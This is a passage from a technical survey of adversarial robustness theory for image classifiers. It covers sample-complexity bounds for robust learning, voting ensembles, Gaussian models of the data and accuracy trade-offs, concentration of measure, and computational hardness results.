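Because H has VC dimension d, its members can produce at most M = (eq/d)^d patterns of errors on q points when q is at least d. At least one pattern with q/5 or more errors must therefore come from at least 2ⁿ/(16M) different subsets.

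But a classifier trained on example i is right throughout U(x_i), because RERM makes no robust errors on its training data in the realizable setting. If it is wrong at z_i, its subset must have left out example i. All the subsets behind the repeated pattern therefore leave out the same q/5 or more examples, and at most 2^(n − q/5) subsets do that. Comparing the two counts gives

2ⁿ/(16M) ≤ 2^(n − q/5), and so 2^(q/5) ≤ 16·(eq/d)^d.

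At q = 60d, the left side is 4,096^d and the right side is 16 × 163.1^d. Even for d = 1, the inequality would require 4,096 ≤ 2,610, which is false, and the left side grows faster as q increases. So q can't exceed 60d.

To apply this to fresh inputs, draw n + 1 examples from P and let the last one be the test example. Since the order of the draws is random, the chance that the vote fails on the last example equals the average share of failures when each example takes a turn as the test. The expected robust error after n training examples is therefore at most

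60d/(n + 1).

For d = 10 and n = 60,000, the size of the MNIST training set, this is 1.0%. The expectation is over random training samples. To get a bound that holds with probability 1 − δ, Hanneke and Shaeiri take a further vote among the classifiers built from the first t examples, for every t from n/4 to n − 1. They do not give a numerical constant for that version.

Running RERM on all 2^60,000 subsets is infeasible, but a random sample of them is enough. The number of subsets needed for each t is proportional to d* + log(n/δ). With n = 60,000, there are 45,000 values of t, so Montasser's method, which needs about d* calls in all, is much less demanding.

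### When no classifier in H is fully robust

The counting proof breaks down in the agnostic setting, where RERM can be wrong on its own training examples. An error at z_i then no longer implies that the subset left out example i. Hanneke and Shaeiri therefore keep the share of classifiers that vote "+" instead of rounding it at one half. They use about two thirds of the sample to form the votes and the remaining third to choose the cutoff with the fewest robust errors. If R* is the robust error of the best classifier in H, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's robust error is at most

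R* + C·( √(R*·(d + log(1/δ))/n) + (d + log(1/δ))/n ).

When R* is zero, the square-root term vanishes and the bound reduces to the realizable one. Montasser's agnostic bound has an extra factor of log²n inside the square root.

No learner can improve on these bounds by more than a constant factor for all perturbation sets at once. One possible perturbation set contains only x itself, which makes robust learning the same as ordinary learning, and ordinary learning already requires this many examples. Hanneke and Shaeiri conclude that, up to constants, robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning when the guarantee must hold for every distribution. It can need more for particular distributions, as researchers have proved for data from two Gaussian classes.

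A particular perturbation set can also make learning easier than d suggests. Montasser and colleagues give an extreme example in which H contains every possible classifier and the adversary can turn any input into any other. The VC dimension is infinite, but only a classifier that always gives the same answer can be robust. In the realizable setting, one example is enough to learn which answer to give. It is still an open problem to find a formula for how many examples each combination of class and perturbation set requires.

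Binomial bagging also helps identify classes for which a proper learner is enough. Suppose that for any collection of classifiers in H, some member of H agrees with their majority wherever fewer than one in p of them dissent. Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that a proper learner can then achieve a robust error of order (p·d·log p + log(1/δ))/n in the realizable setting. No finite p works for the class with private errors, because the vote can be nearly unanimous at every point while each member of a group has errors somewhere.

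### Applying the bound to image classifiers

When two labels are equally common, a classifier that always gives the same answer has a robust error of 50% against any attack, so a bound on robust error is useful only if it is below 50%. With n = 60,000, the bound of 60d/(n + 1) is below 50% only if d is at most 500. Linear classifiers on MNIST have d = 785, so their bound is 78.5%.

Suppose d is ten million for a network. With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the bound is about 12,000, which guarantees nothing because a probability is never more than 1. Getting the bound below 50% would take 1.2 billion independent examples. The record CIFAR-10 network used 300 million generated images, which would be too few even if they had been real photographs.

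A sharper proof could reduce the constant 60, but not by enough, because for any class with d far larger than n, every learner does badly on some distribution even without an adversary. Ordinary learning theory has the same difficulty with large networks, which often classify new images well even though distribution-free bounds don't predict this. Explaining their robust error would require assumptions about the data or the training method, and these theorems by design make none about the data.

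Some of the theorems' assumptions are also doubtful for networks. The learner must know U, because RERM checks every training input against it. The theorems are also stated for two labels, while CIFAR-10 has ten. Montasser and colleagues explain that their 2019 results extend to more labels if a related quantity, the graph dimension, replaces d.

The assumption of exact RERM is more demanding. In the counting proof, every classifier trained on example i must be right at z_i, wherever in U(x_i) that point lies. A network trained with PGD has learned from the points that PGD found, and may still be wrong at z_i. If that happens often, classifiers trained on subsets that include example i can make the same errors as those trained on subsets that leave it out, and the two counts no longer contradict each other. The agnostic proof allows errors on the training sample, but it still assumes that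 each trained classifier makes as few as any member of H could. Its guarantee is also still relative to the best member of H, however poor, and adding voters does not change this.

### Competing against a slightly stronger adversary

Another way around the failure of RERM is to ask for a little less. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance* (2022) introduced a setting with two perturbation sets, U(x) and a larger set V(x). The attacker may use only U, but the learner's result is compared with the best that H can achieve against V:

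R_U(output) ≤ (lowest R_V of any h in H) + α.

If U and V are balls, U has radius ε and V has radius (1 + τ)ε, where τ is the tolerance. With ε = 8/255 and τ = 0.25, the learner must resist changes of up to 8/255 about as well as the best member of H resists changes of up to 10/255. Few users would care about the difference, since the choice of ε is somewhat arbitrary.

*Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2025) gives a learner for this setting that calls RERM only once. It runs RERM against the larger set V, then smooths the resulting classifier by giving each input z the majority label in a small ball of radius τε around z. An error at a single point disappears because the point has no volume and so doesn't affect the majority.

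Suppose the smoothed classifier is wrong at some z in U(x). The original classifier must then be wrong on at least half of the small ball around z, and that ball lies inside V(x). So whenever the smoothed classifier makes a robust error, the original classifier is wrong on a region of V(x) with a guaranteed minimum volume. A finite list of test points in V(x) is enough to detect all such regions, which reduces the problem to the case of finitely many corruptions. Only the proof uses this list, so the learner never has to construct it.

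In D dimensions, the small ball takes up a fraction (τ/(1 + τ))^D of the larger one. For a CIFAR-10 image, with D = 3,072 and τ = 0.25, that is about 10^(−2147). Fortunately, only its logarithm enters the bound. In the realizable setting, the number of examples is of order

( d·(log d + D·log(1 + 1/τ)) + log(1/δ) )/α,

leaving out some logarithmic factors. Here D·log(1 + 1/τ) is about 4,900, so the requirement is thousands of times larger than d/α. Montasser's bound of order d/α has neither D nor τ in it and needs no tolerance. Tolerance therefore no longer saves examples in these bounds, but it does replace a vote among many RERM classifiers with a local vote by one.

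The smoothing step is necessary because, as Ashtiani and colleagues prove, proper learners can fail for a class of VC dimension 1 even with tolerance. The class with private errors shows how this can happen. If the inputs are far enough apart that even the larger sets V(x) do not overlap, the best classifier has no errors in any V(x) that matters. But a proper learner must still output a classifier with private errors, and these can all lie inside the smaller sets U(x).

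Two other papers rule out isolated errors by assumption. *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* (2022) studies when RERM on a larger set is enough, and its positive results require extra conditions on the class and the perturbation sets. *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (2022) keeps the full set for comparison but tests the learner on a smaller one. RERM then works if every classifier that fails under one change in the smaller set also fails under a ball of nearby changes in the full set. This condition is plausible for networks because their scores are continuous, but the ball could be extremely small.

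### Votes among adversarially trained networks

Averaging twelve networks gave almost no protection against FGSM in 2014, but those networks had learned only from clean images. The theorems concern votes among classifiers that are each robust on their own training data. *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models* (Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) tested a setting closer to that of the theorems by taking majority votes of three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. The table gives robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 under a version of AutoAttack adapted to votes. MART, TRADES-AWP and PGD+HE are variants of adversarial training.

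| Voters | Best single voter | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Three TRADES networks with different random starts | 54.08% | 54.9% |
| One PGD, one MART and one TRADES network | 54.86% | 57.32% |
| One PGD, one TRADES-AWP and one PGD+HE network | 57.6% | 59.84% |

The PGD network in the second vote had a robust accuracy of 46.94%, yet it made a better third voter than another TRADES network did, so diversity evidently matters more than the strength of each voter. Voting among three networks trained by the same method gained less than one percentage point, so an attacker could usually find one change that fooled at least two of them.

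These accuracies are upper bounds, and votes are particularly hard to attack because a vote count has no useful gradient. At each step, Devvrit and colleagues attacked the least confident of the networks that were still correct. A more obvious attack, on the sum of the networks' scores, left the second vote with an accuracy of 65.22%, about eight points higher than their attack did.

Other experiments combined the networks differently. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022), drawing one of eight separately trained ResNet-20 networks at random for each prediction improved robust accuracy by less than 3%. In *Revisiting Ensembles in an Adversarial Context* (2020), eight networks trained at an ℓ2 size of 0.22 together matched the robust accuracy of one network trained at 0.5, and each was substantially more accurate on clean images than that network.

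Devvrit and colleagues trained their voters on the same images and varied the random start or the loss, whereas bagging varies the images. They mention an earlier study of ensembles that included bagging, but note that it used weak attacks and did not take majority votes. Hanneke and Shaeiri ask, but do not answer, whether voting among networks adversarially trained on random subsamples would reduce robust overfitting.

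The theory gives some reason for hope, since bagging removes errors that depend on which examples a network happened to see, but not errors that most of the networks share. Attacks transfer between networks trained on separate halves of MNIST, which suggests that many errors are shared. Each subsample would also contain only about 25,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, which would probably make the individual networks less robust. The counting proof limits the shared errors to 60d examples, but for a large network that is far more than the number of images in the data set.

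## Two Gaussian models: the price in data and in accuracy

The 2026 bounds on robust learning hold for every distribution, so they must allow for the hardest ones. Even on an easy distribution, robust learning can need far more examples than ordinary learning. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* for two round Gaussian clouds of points, one for each label.

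### One example is enough without an adversary

In their model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is

x = yμ + σg.

Here μ is a fixed vector of length √D that the learner does not know. The D coordinates of g are independent standard normal draws, and σ, which is at most of order D^(1/4), sets the amount of noise.

Take D = 10,000 and σ = 5, and let every coordinate of μ be +1 or −1, so that the noise in each coordinate is five times the signal. A learner with a single example (x₁, y₁) can use w = y₁x₁ as the weights of a linear classifier. If g₁ is the noise in w, the score of a fresh positive example is

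w·x = (μ + σg₁)·(μ + σg) = ‖μ‖² + σμ·(g₁ + g) + σ²g₁·g.

The first term is 10,000. The second is typically about 700 and the third about 2,500, because the noise largely cancels over 10,000 coordinates while the signal adds up. The classifier is wrong on fewer than one in 10,000 new examples.

An attacker can lower the score by ε‖w‖₁, as FGSM does on any linear model. The coordinates of w are mostly noise and have an average size of about 4, so an attack with ε = 0.25 lowers the score by about 10,200, and more than half of the fresh examples are misclassified. A classifier that uses μ itself as the weights is robust, because its score is 10,000 give or take 500 and the same attack lowers it by only 2,500.

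Averaging y_i·x_i over n examples divides the noise in w by √n. In this case, four examples bring the robust error below 1%. With D = 100 million and σ = 50, one example is still enough to bring the ordinary error below 1%, but bringing the robust error below 1% takes about 120 examples. Schmidt and colleagues prove that on the order of ε²√D examples are enough for any ε up to 1/4. For very small changes, with ε below D^(−1/4)/4, one example is enough for robustness too.

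### Why every learner pays

A cleverer method than averaging can save at most a logarithmic factor. Schmidt and colleagues prove that the expected robust error of every learner, linear or not, is at least (1 − 1/D)/2 when

n ≤ c·ε²√D/ln D,

where c is a constant. That is hardly better than always giving the same answer.

The proof draws each coordinate of μ from a standard normal distribution. After n examples, the best estimate of μ is m = (y₁x₁ + … + y_n·x_n)/(n + σ²). Given only the training data, a new positive example is normally distributed around m and a new negative one around −m, with the same spread. The adversary subtracts m from positive examples and adds it to negative ones. Both classes then have the same distribution, centered at zero, so any classifier is wrong half the time.

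The adversary may do this whenever no coordinate of m exceeds ε. With D = 100 million, σ = 50 and four examples, a typical coordinate of m is about 0.04, and the largest is usually below 0.25. Every learner then has an expected robust error of at least 48%. The adversary needs to know the training data but not the classifier, so the same change transfers to every classifier trained on those data.

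### Digits, photographs and house numbers

Schmidt and colleagues looked for the same gap in real images by training networks with PGD on subsets of three data sets. On SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, ordinary accuracy levelled off with far fewer training images than robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a network correctly classified almost all attacked training images but only 47% of attacked test images. On MNIST, robust accuracy was about 90% and differed little between training and test images.

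A second model explains why MNIST is easier. In this model, every coordinate is +1 or −1 and agrees with yμ slightly more than half the time. As in the first model, one example is enough for low ordinary error, but linear classifiers need many more for low robust error. A classifier that first rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1 removes every change smaller than 1, so it needs only one example for low robust error too. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and when Schmidt and colleagues put a fixed thresholding layer at the front of their MNIST networks, the networks needed far fewer images to become robust. At ε = 0.1, this layer alone gave nearly the best robust accuracy then known, without adversarial training. It made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

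### No extra cost in the worst case

The Gaussian result does not contradict the 2026 theorems of Montasser and Hanneke and Shaeiri, which compare the hardest distribution for robust learning with the hardest one for ordinary learning. For linear classifiers and a fixed allowed error, the numbers of examples grow as follows:

| Distribution | Ordinary learning | Robust learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian model | 1 | about √D |
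| Hardest distribution | about D | about D |

The hardest distributions put their probability on about D points that linear classifiers can label in every possible way. The labels of some points give no information about the labels of the others, so the learner has to see most of the points even without an adversary. The Gaussian model is so easy that its robust version still needs far fewer than D examples.

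Schmidt and colleagues ended their paper by asking whether on the order of D examples are enough to learn a linear classifier robustly. Cullina and colleagues showed in the same year that this many are enough, up to a logarithmic factor, and the 2026 theorems removed that factor.

The gap can be much wider than √D. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) describes inputs whose first D − 1 coordinates are +1 or −1 at random. An unknown rule assigns a label to each combination, and the last coordinate is a tiny number with the same sign as the label. A classifier that uses the sign of the last coordinate is always right and needs no training data. But an attacker can set that coordinate to zero, so the learner then has to know the rule. With 23 coordinates there are about 4.2 million combinations, so a learner with 50,000 examples has to guess on nearly 99%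 of inputs, even though a perfectly robust classifier exists.

This is also consistent with the 2026 theorems. A class that contains a robust classifier for every possible rule has a VC dimension of at least 4.2 million, so the distribution-free bounds require millions of examples even for ordinary learning.

### Examples without labels

In the Gaussian model, nearly all the extra examples can be unlabelled. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, and Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, proved this independently. Their method is self-training: the learner builds an ordinary classifier from the labelled examples, uses it to guess a label ŷ for every unlabelled one, and then averages ŷ_i·x_i over the unlabelled examples. The resulting weights are

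(average of ŷ_i·y_i)·μ + σ·(average of ŷ_i·g_i).

If a third of the guesses are wrong, the first average is 1/3. This shortens the μ part of the weights without changing its direction, and a linear classifier's answers depend only on the direction of its weights. Carmon and colleagues show that the noise term shrinks towards zero as the number of unlabelled examples grows, even though the wrong guesses depend on the noise. Uesato and colleagues prove that one labelled example and on the order of ε²√D unlabelled ones are enough for a robust error of 1%. Averaging needs the same number of labelled examples, up to a constant.

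Irrelevant data make the method less efficient. If only half of the unlabelled examples belong to either class, the bound of Carmon and colleagues requires twice as many relevant examples, and so four times as many unlabelled examples in total.

For neural networks, Carmon and colleagues trained one network in the ordinary way to guess the missing labels, then trained a second network robustly on all the images. They expanded CIFAR-10 with 500,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection CIFAR-10 came from, using a classifier to select images that seemed to belong to its ten classes. At ε = 8/255, accuracy under the strongest attack they tried was 62.5%, compared with 55.4% for TRADES without the extra images. Accuracy on clean images rose from 84.9% to 89.7%. Ordinary self-training on the same images gave 96.4% on clean images and 0% under attack, so the extra data helped robustness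 only when combined with robust training.

An experiment on SVHN measured separately how much extra images and their labels improve robust accuracy. With 73,000 labelled images, robust accuracy at ε = 4/255 was 75.3%. Adding 531,000 unlabelled images raised it to 86.0%, and including their true labels added only 0.4 points.

Uesato and colleagues explain why labels matter so little by splitting the robust error in two:

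R_U(h) ≤ err(h) + Pr[ h(z) ≠ h(x) for some z in U(x) ].

The second term depends only on whether the prediction stays the same, so a learner can reduce it without labels. It is also the larger term in practice. For the 2017 CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD, it was at least three times the ordinary error. Consistent with this, giving half of the extra images wrong labels lowered robust accuracy by less than ten percentage points.

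Their best CIFAR-10 result shows less clearly what the images contributed. Accuracy under a strong attack rose from 52.58% for TRADES to 56.30%, but the new network was also about three times as deep. At equal depth, the gain was only 0.77 points. Going from 200,000 to 500,000 extra images made the result worse, probably because more of them showed none of the ten classes. More recent training has largely replaced collected images with generated ones.

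### A distribution on which robustness costs accuracy

Extra data cannot help if no classifier is both accurate and robust. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a distribution for which no such classifier exists. One strong feature equals the label y with probability p ≥ 1/2 and −y otherwise. Each of the D weak features is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

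With D = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of one weak feature matches the label only 51% of the time. The average of all the weak features has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.87% of the time. If p = 0.95, the strong feature is right 95% of the time, so a classifier trained for the highest ordinary accuracy will rely mainly on the weak ones. An attacker with ε = 2η = 0.06 can move the mean of every weak feature from ηy to −ηy. The weak features then have the same distribution as in the other class, and the classifier that averages them is almost always wrong.

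The same attack limits every classifier. Let u be a classifier's error rate on examples whose strong feature is right, and v its error rate on those whose strong feature is wrong. Its ordinary error is

β = pu + (1 − p)v.

Now take an example whose strong feature is right, and reverse its weak features. The result has the same distribution as an unaltered example of the other class whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier assigns such inputs to that other class with probability 1 − v, so it labels the attacked example correctly with probability only v. By the same argument, it labels an attacked example whose strong feature is wrong correctly with probability u. Robust accuracy is therefore at most

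pv + (1 − p)u ≤ (p/(1 − p))·((1 − p)v + pu) = βp/(1 − p).

The inequality holds because p is at least 1/2, which makes 1 − p no larger than p²/(1 − p).

For p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19, so a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy has a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and one with 96% has at most 76%. At 95% ordinary accuracy the bound is also 95%, which a classifier achieves by using only the strong feature. Even a learner that knows the distribution exactly has to trade ordinary accuracy against robust accuracy.

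The weak features are non-robust features, as Ilyas and colleagues defined the term a year later. Tsipras and colleagues offer the model as a possible reason why adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images. In their experiments on small subsets of MNIST, adversarial training improved accuracy on clean images, but with more data it gave lower accuracy than ordinary training. This result would fit the model if ordinary networks need many examples to exploit weak features.

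### How far apart are the classes?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that real image classes do not overlap as these Gaussians do. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each training image to the nearest one with a different label.

| Data set | Usual ε | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
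| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The last two figures exclude a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. In every row, the distance is more than twice ε, so the perturbation sets of differently labelled images do not overlap.

If classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest class has no robust errors for any ε below r, because an altered input is less than r from its own class and more than r from every other. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods and is not intrinsic to image classification.

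The measurements are weaker evidence than they seem, because a sample from the model of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test. In a sample of 50,000 examples with 10,000 weak features each, any two examples with different labels will almost certainly differ by more than 4 in some coordinate, while the attack needs to change each coordinate by only 0.06. Random points in thousands of dimensions are far apart even when the distributions they come from overlap. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem concerns distributions and that they measured samples. They infer that close pairs must be rare, but close pairs are just as rare in the Gaussian model, where the trade-off still exists.

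Human vision is a better argument that accuracy and robustness are compatible. Prach and Lampert point out that people usually achieve both on these tasks, though some CIFAR-10 images become unrecognizable at ε = 8/255. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated this argument, noting that networks outscore people on some benchmarks, possibly by using brittle features that people ignore.

### What limits current networks

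Much of the shortfall arises because robustness on training images doesn't fully carry over to new ones. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified about 93% of attacked training images but 43.5% of attacked test images. Adding dropout to TRADES on SVHN raised robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4% and ordinary accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1%. The original network therefore hadn't reached a point where raising either accuracy required lowering the other. The record CIFAR-10 network likewise beats the 2017 one on both clean and attacked images.

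Prach and Lampert measured the effect of data using networks in which no layer can enlarge a change to its input, so that each prediction comes with a certified size below which no change to the image can alter it. These networks could fit the CIFAR-10 training images almost perfectly with certificates, so they have enough capacity for the present amount of data. On test images, each doubling of the training set added about five points of certified accuracy at an ℓ2 size of 36/255, and one network reached 61.7%. At five points per doubling, reaching 90% would take about six more doublings, or about three million images, and probably more, since the gains shrink as accuracy approaches 100%.

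Prach and Lampert also found directions in CIFAR-10 that resemble the weak features of the second Gaussian model. Principal component analysis sorts the 3,072 directions of the image space by how much the images vary along them. Removing the first 512 leaves only about 2% of the variance, but an ordinary network trained on the rest still reached about 85% accuracy. The 16 directions with the most variance hold about 72% of it. An ordinary network could fit the training images from those 16 alone, but it classified only about 43% of test images correctly. When they kept these 16 and the low-variance directions and removed everything in between, ordinary accuracy was 86% and robust accuracy was 35%.

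## Constructed tasks where robustness is impossible or too costly to compute

Researchers have constructed tasks where every slightly imperfect classifier is vulnerable to adversarial examples, and others where finding a robust classifier would take impractically long. More training data would not help with either.

### Two spheres

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) describes a task in which inputs are spread evenly over two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3. The label is the sphere the input lies on. A classifier that checks whether the input's length exceeds 1.15 is never wrong and withstands any ℓ2 change below 0.15.

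With D = 500, a network with two hidden layers trained on 50 million points made no mistakes on 20 million fresh ones. Yet a gradient search that stayed on the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points. By comparison, the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

Errors can be this rare and this close because of how high-dimensional spheres distribute their area. Each coordinate of a random point on the inner sphere is roughly normal with a standard deviation of 1/√D, which is 0.045 here. Nearly all of the sphere is therefore close to the equator, whichever point we call the pole. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 1% of the inner sphere. By the isoperimetric inequality, the average distance from the other points to the nearest error is greatest when the errors form a cap around one pole. A cap with 1% of the area begins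 2.33 standard deviations from the equator, at a height of 0.104, so a typical point has to move only about that far to reach it.

In general, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − err)/√D,

where Φ⁻¹(1 − err) is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability err.

| Error rate on the inner sphere | Largest average distance, D = 500 | Largest average distance, D = 50,000 |
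|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.104 | 0.010 |
| 0.1% | 0.138 | 0.014 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.233 | 0.023 |

Making errors 100,000 times rarer little more than doubles the distance. The bound holds for every classifier, regardless of how it was trained. Gilmer and colleagues also trained 60 networks of three different designs, and all had distances close to the bound. These networks were about as robust as their error rates allowed, so making them much more robust would require making them more accurate.

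The bound does not apply when the error rate is exactly zero, which is achievable on this task. A simple network whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid learned a perfect classifier from unlimited data. When trained on only a million examples, the same network made no errors on 20 million test points, but most of the ellipsoid's 500 axes had the wrong length and adversarial examples existed. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) constructs a robust classifier from the distances between inputs. Two random points on the inner sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart, while a point on the outer sphere is about 1.64 from any of them, and a small change to a test point does not remove that difference.

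### Other concentrated distributions

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extended the argument to any distribution with concentration of measure, the property that makes the spheres difficult. Let c(ε) be the largest share of inputs that can lie farther than ε from any set containing at least half of the probability. The distribution is concentrated if c(ε) is close to zero even for small ε.

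They prove that if a classifier's ordinary error is above c(ε₁), more than half of all inputs lie within ε₁ of a misclassified input, and all but a fraction c(ε₂) lie within ε₁ + ε₂ of one.

To prove the first part, suppose that at least half of the inputs, by probability, are farther than ε₁ from every error. By the definition of c, at most a share c(ε₁) of all inputs can be farther than ε₁ from this set. The errors make up more than c(ε₁), so at least one error must be within ε₁ of an input in the set, which contradicts the assumption. The second part follows by applying the definition of c again to the set of inputs within ε₁ of an error.

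An error here is an answer at z that differs from z's own correct label, whereas R_U compares the answer with the label of the original x. The two definitions agree if no permitted change alters the correct label.

Suppose images consist of 784 independent pixels, each black or white, and a classifier is wrong on 1% of them. Because the pixels are independent, the share of images more than b pixel changes away from any error is at most e^(−b²/D)/err, where D is the number of pixels and err is the error rate. With b = 85 this is just under 1%, so an attacker who may change 85 pixels can fool the classifier on at least 99% of images. With a hundred times as many pixels, 850 changes are enough, which is about 1% of the image. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) proves that an attacker can also find such changes in polynomial time.

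Pixels in photographs are far from independent. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, therefore allowed each class to have any distribution over images with pixel values between 0 and 1, as long as its density is nowhere more than B times that of uniform noise. If the classifier gives a class's label to at most half of all possible images, a random member of that class is either misclassified or within an ℓ2 distance ε of an error with probability at least

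1 − B·e^(−2πε²)/(2πε).

For B = 1 and ε = 1, this is 99.97%. On a CIFAR-10-sized image, a change of that length alters pixels by a root-mean-square average of less than 5 of the 255 brightness steps. But B = 1 means that the class is uniform noise. If each pixel in the class varied over only half of its range, B would be 2^3072, and the bound would guarantee nothing until ε reached about 18. A change that large has a root-mean-square average of a third of the range from black to white, which would ruin most photographs.

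The theorem is even weaker for the ℓ∞ norm, where the formula is the same but ε has to be far smaller. At the standard ε of 8/255, the formula subtracts about 5 from 1 even when the images are pure noise, so the bound is negative and guarantees nothing. A better proof would not improve the bound much, because some sets of images expand almost this slowly in the ℓ∞ norm, as Shafahi and colleagues note.

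Shafahi and colleagues also proved that enlarging MNIST digits by repeating pixels leaves the best achievable robustness unchanged relative to the size of the image, which agrees with Tanay and Griffin's result for linear classifiers. In their experiments, the content of the images mattered much more than the number of pixels. CIFAR-10 images have almost the same number of coordinates as digits enlarged to 56 × 56, yet CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues suggest that this is because photographs are more varied, which gives their classes a lower B.

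### Are real images concentrated enough?

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that real data may lie near a structured surface of much lower dimension, so the theorems for spheres need not apply. Researchers can test whether concentration rules out robustness, without knowing the distribution, by looking for a region that contains, say, 5% of the images and has few other images within ε of it. If they find one, concentration cannot force a classifier with 5% error to be fragile.

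In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) looked for such regions by covering dense clusters of images with boxes and treating everything outside the boxes as the error region. They counted the test images within ε of the error region and compared the result with those of the networks that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017.

| Data and ℓ∞ size | Images in the region | Images within ε of it | Network's error, clean | Network's error, attacked |
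|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.35% | 8.28% | 1.20% | 10.70% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 14.22% | 29.21% | 12.70% | 52.96% |

On MNIST, the network was close to the best region the search found. On CIFAR-10, concentration could account for at most a little over half of the network's errors under attack, and probably less, because the search was not guaranteed to find the best region.

Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, found better sets by using half-spaces, which contain everything on one side of a flat boundary. The ℓ∞ distance from an image x to the boundary w·x + b = 0 is |w·x + b|/‖w‖₁, by the same calculation that gives FGSM on a linear model. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this raised the estimated robust accuracy that concentration permits from about 82% to above 93%. The record network reaches 73.71%,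 so concentration can explain at most about 7 of the 26 percentage points by which it falls short of perfect robust accuracy.

However, the search finds regions of images, not classifiers, and nobody has trained a network whose errors all fall in one of these half-spaces. The search also ignores labels, although real classifiers tend to fail on ambiguous images. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) restricts the search to regions where the labels are sufficiently uncertain, which can only lower the estimate of how robust a classifier could be.

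### A robust classifier that no efficient learner can find

Even if a robust classifier exists, finding it may take too much computation. In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Lee, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) proved that for a broad range of tasks, if a robust classifier exists, a learner with unlimited computing time can find one from relatively few examples. They then constructed a task on which a linear classifier quickly learns to be accurate, but no efficient algorithm of a very common type learns to be robust.

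In the statistical query model, which Michael Kearns introduced in 1993, the learner chooses a function of one labelled example, with values between −1 and 1, and receives the function's average over the data distribution P, accurate to within some tolerance. It never sees individual examples. A tolerance of 0.01 corresponds to averaging over about 10,000 examples. Gradient descent fits this model because the gradient of the average loss is itself an average over examples. Adversarial training also fits, because PGD computes each attacked image from one example and the current weights.

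The construction hides the robust pattern in a secret direction. A simplified version has three steps:

1. Choose a random direction v in D-dimensional space.
2. Make the inputs ordinary normal noise in every direction at right angles to v. Along v, place "+" inputs on thin layers where v·x is a whole number and "−" inputs on layers halfway between, and give the layers probabilities that follow a bell curve.
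3. Add one more coordinate, equal to 0.05 for "+" and −0.05 for "−".

As in Prach and Lampert's example, the extra coordinate reveals the label but is easy to erase, here with a change of 0.05. Anyone who knows v can instead classify a point by the kind of layer nearest to it, and this answer stays correct under any ℓ2 change below 0.25.

When D = 1,000, a list of about 10^2004 directions is enough to include one within 0.02 of v, which is close enough to withstand changes of 0.1. By the formula for finite classes, ln(|H|/δ)/α, about 92,000 examples are enough to pick a direction from this list with a robust error of at most 5%, with 99% confidence. That is a modest amount of data, but no computer could check 10^2004 directions one by one.

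Queries do not help the learner find v efficiently. To test a direction u, the learner could ask for the average of y·cos(2π u·x). The answer is 1 if u is exactly v. For a random u, it is typically below 0.000000003, and distinguishing that from zero would take about 10¹⁷ examples. Wrong directions therefore all look alike, so the learner cannot tell which way to move. Comparing the two classes' averages or variances along v hardly helps, because these differ by less than a millionth. Halving the distance between layers makes the differences smaller than 10⁻³⁰, while the robust classifier still withstands changes up to 0.125. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues used this kind of argument to prove that, for their task, robust learning takes exponentially more computation than ordinary learning in the statistical query model.

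The voting methods of Montasser and of Hanneke and Shaeiri cannot avoid this cost, because they assume that someone can already compute RERM.

A lower bound for statistical query algorithms does not apply to algorithms outside that model. *Non-Gaussian Component Analysis via Lattice Basis Reduction* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2021) showed that a technique from number theory can find v quickly if the layers have no thickness. The technique fails if the layers have a little noise.

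### Hardness from cryptography

Proving a result for all efficient algorithms requires assuming that some problem is computationally hard. In a second paper, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (2018), Bubeck, Lee and colleagues assumed that factoring large numbers is hard. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan developed the approach further in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019).

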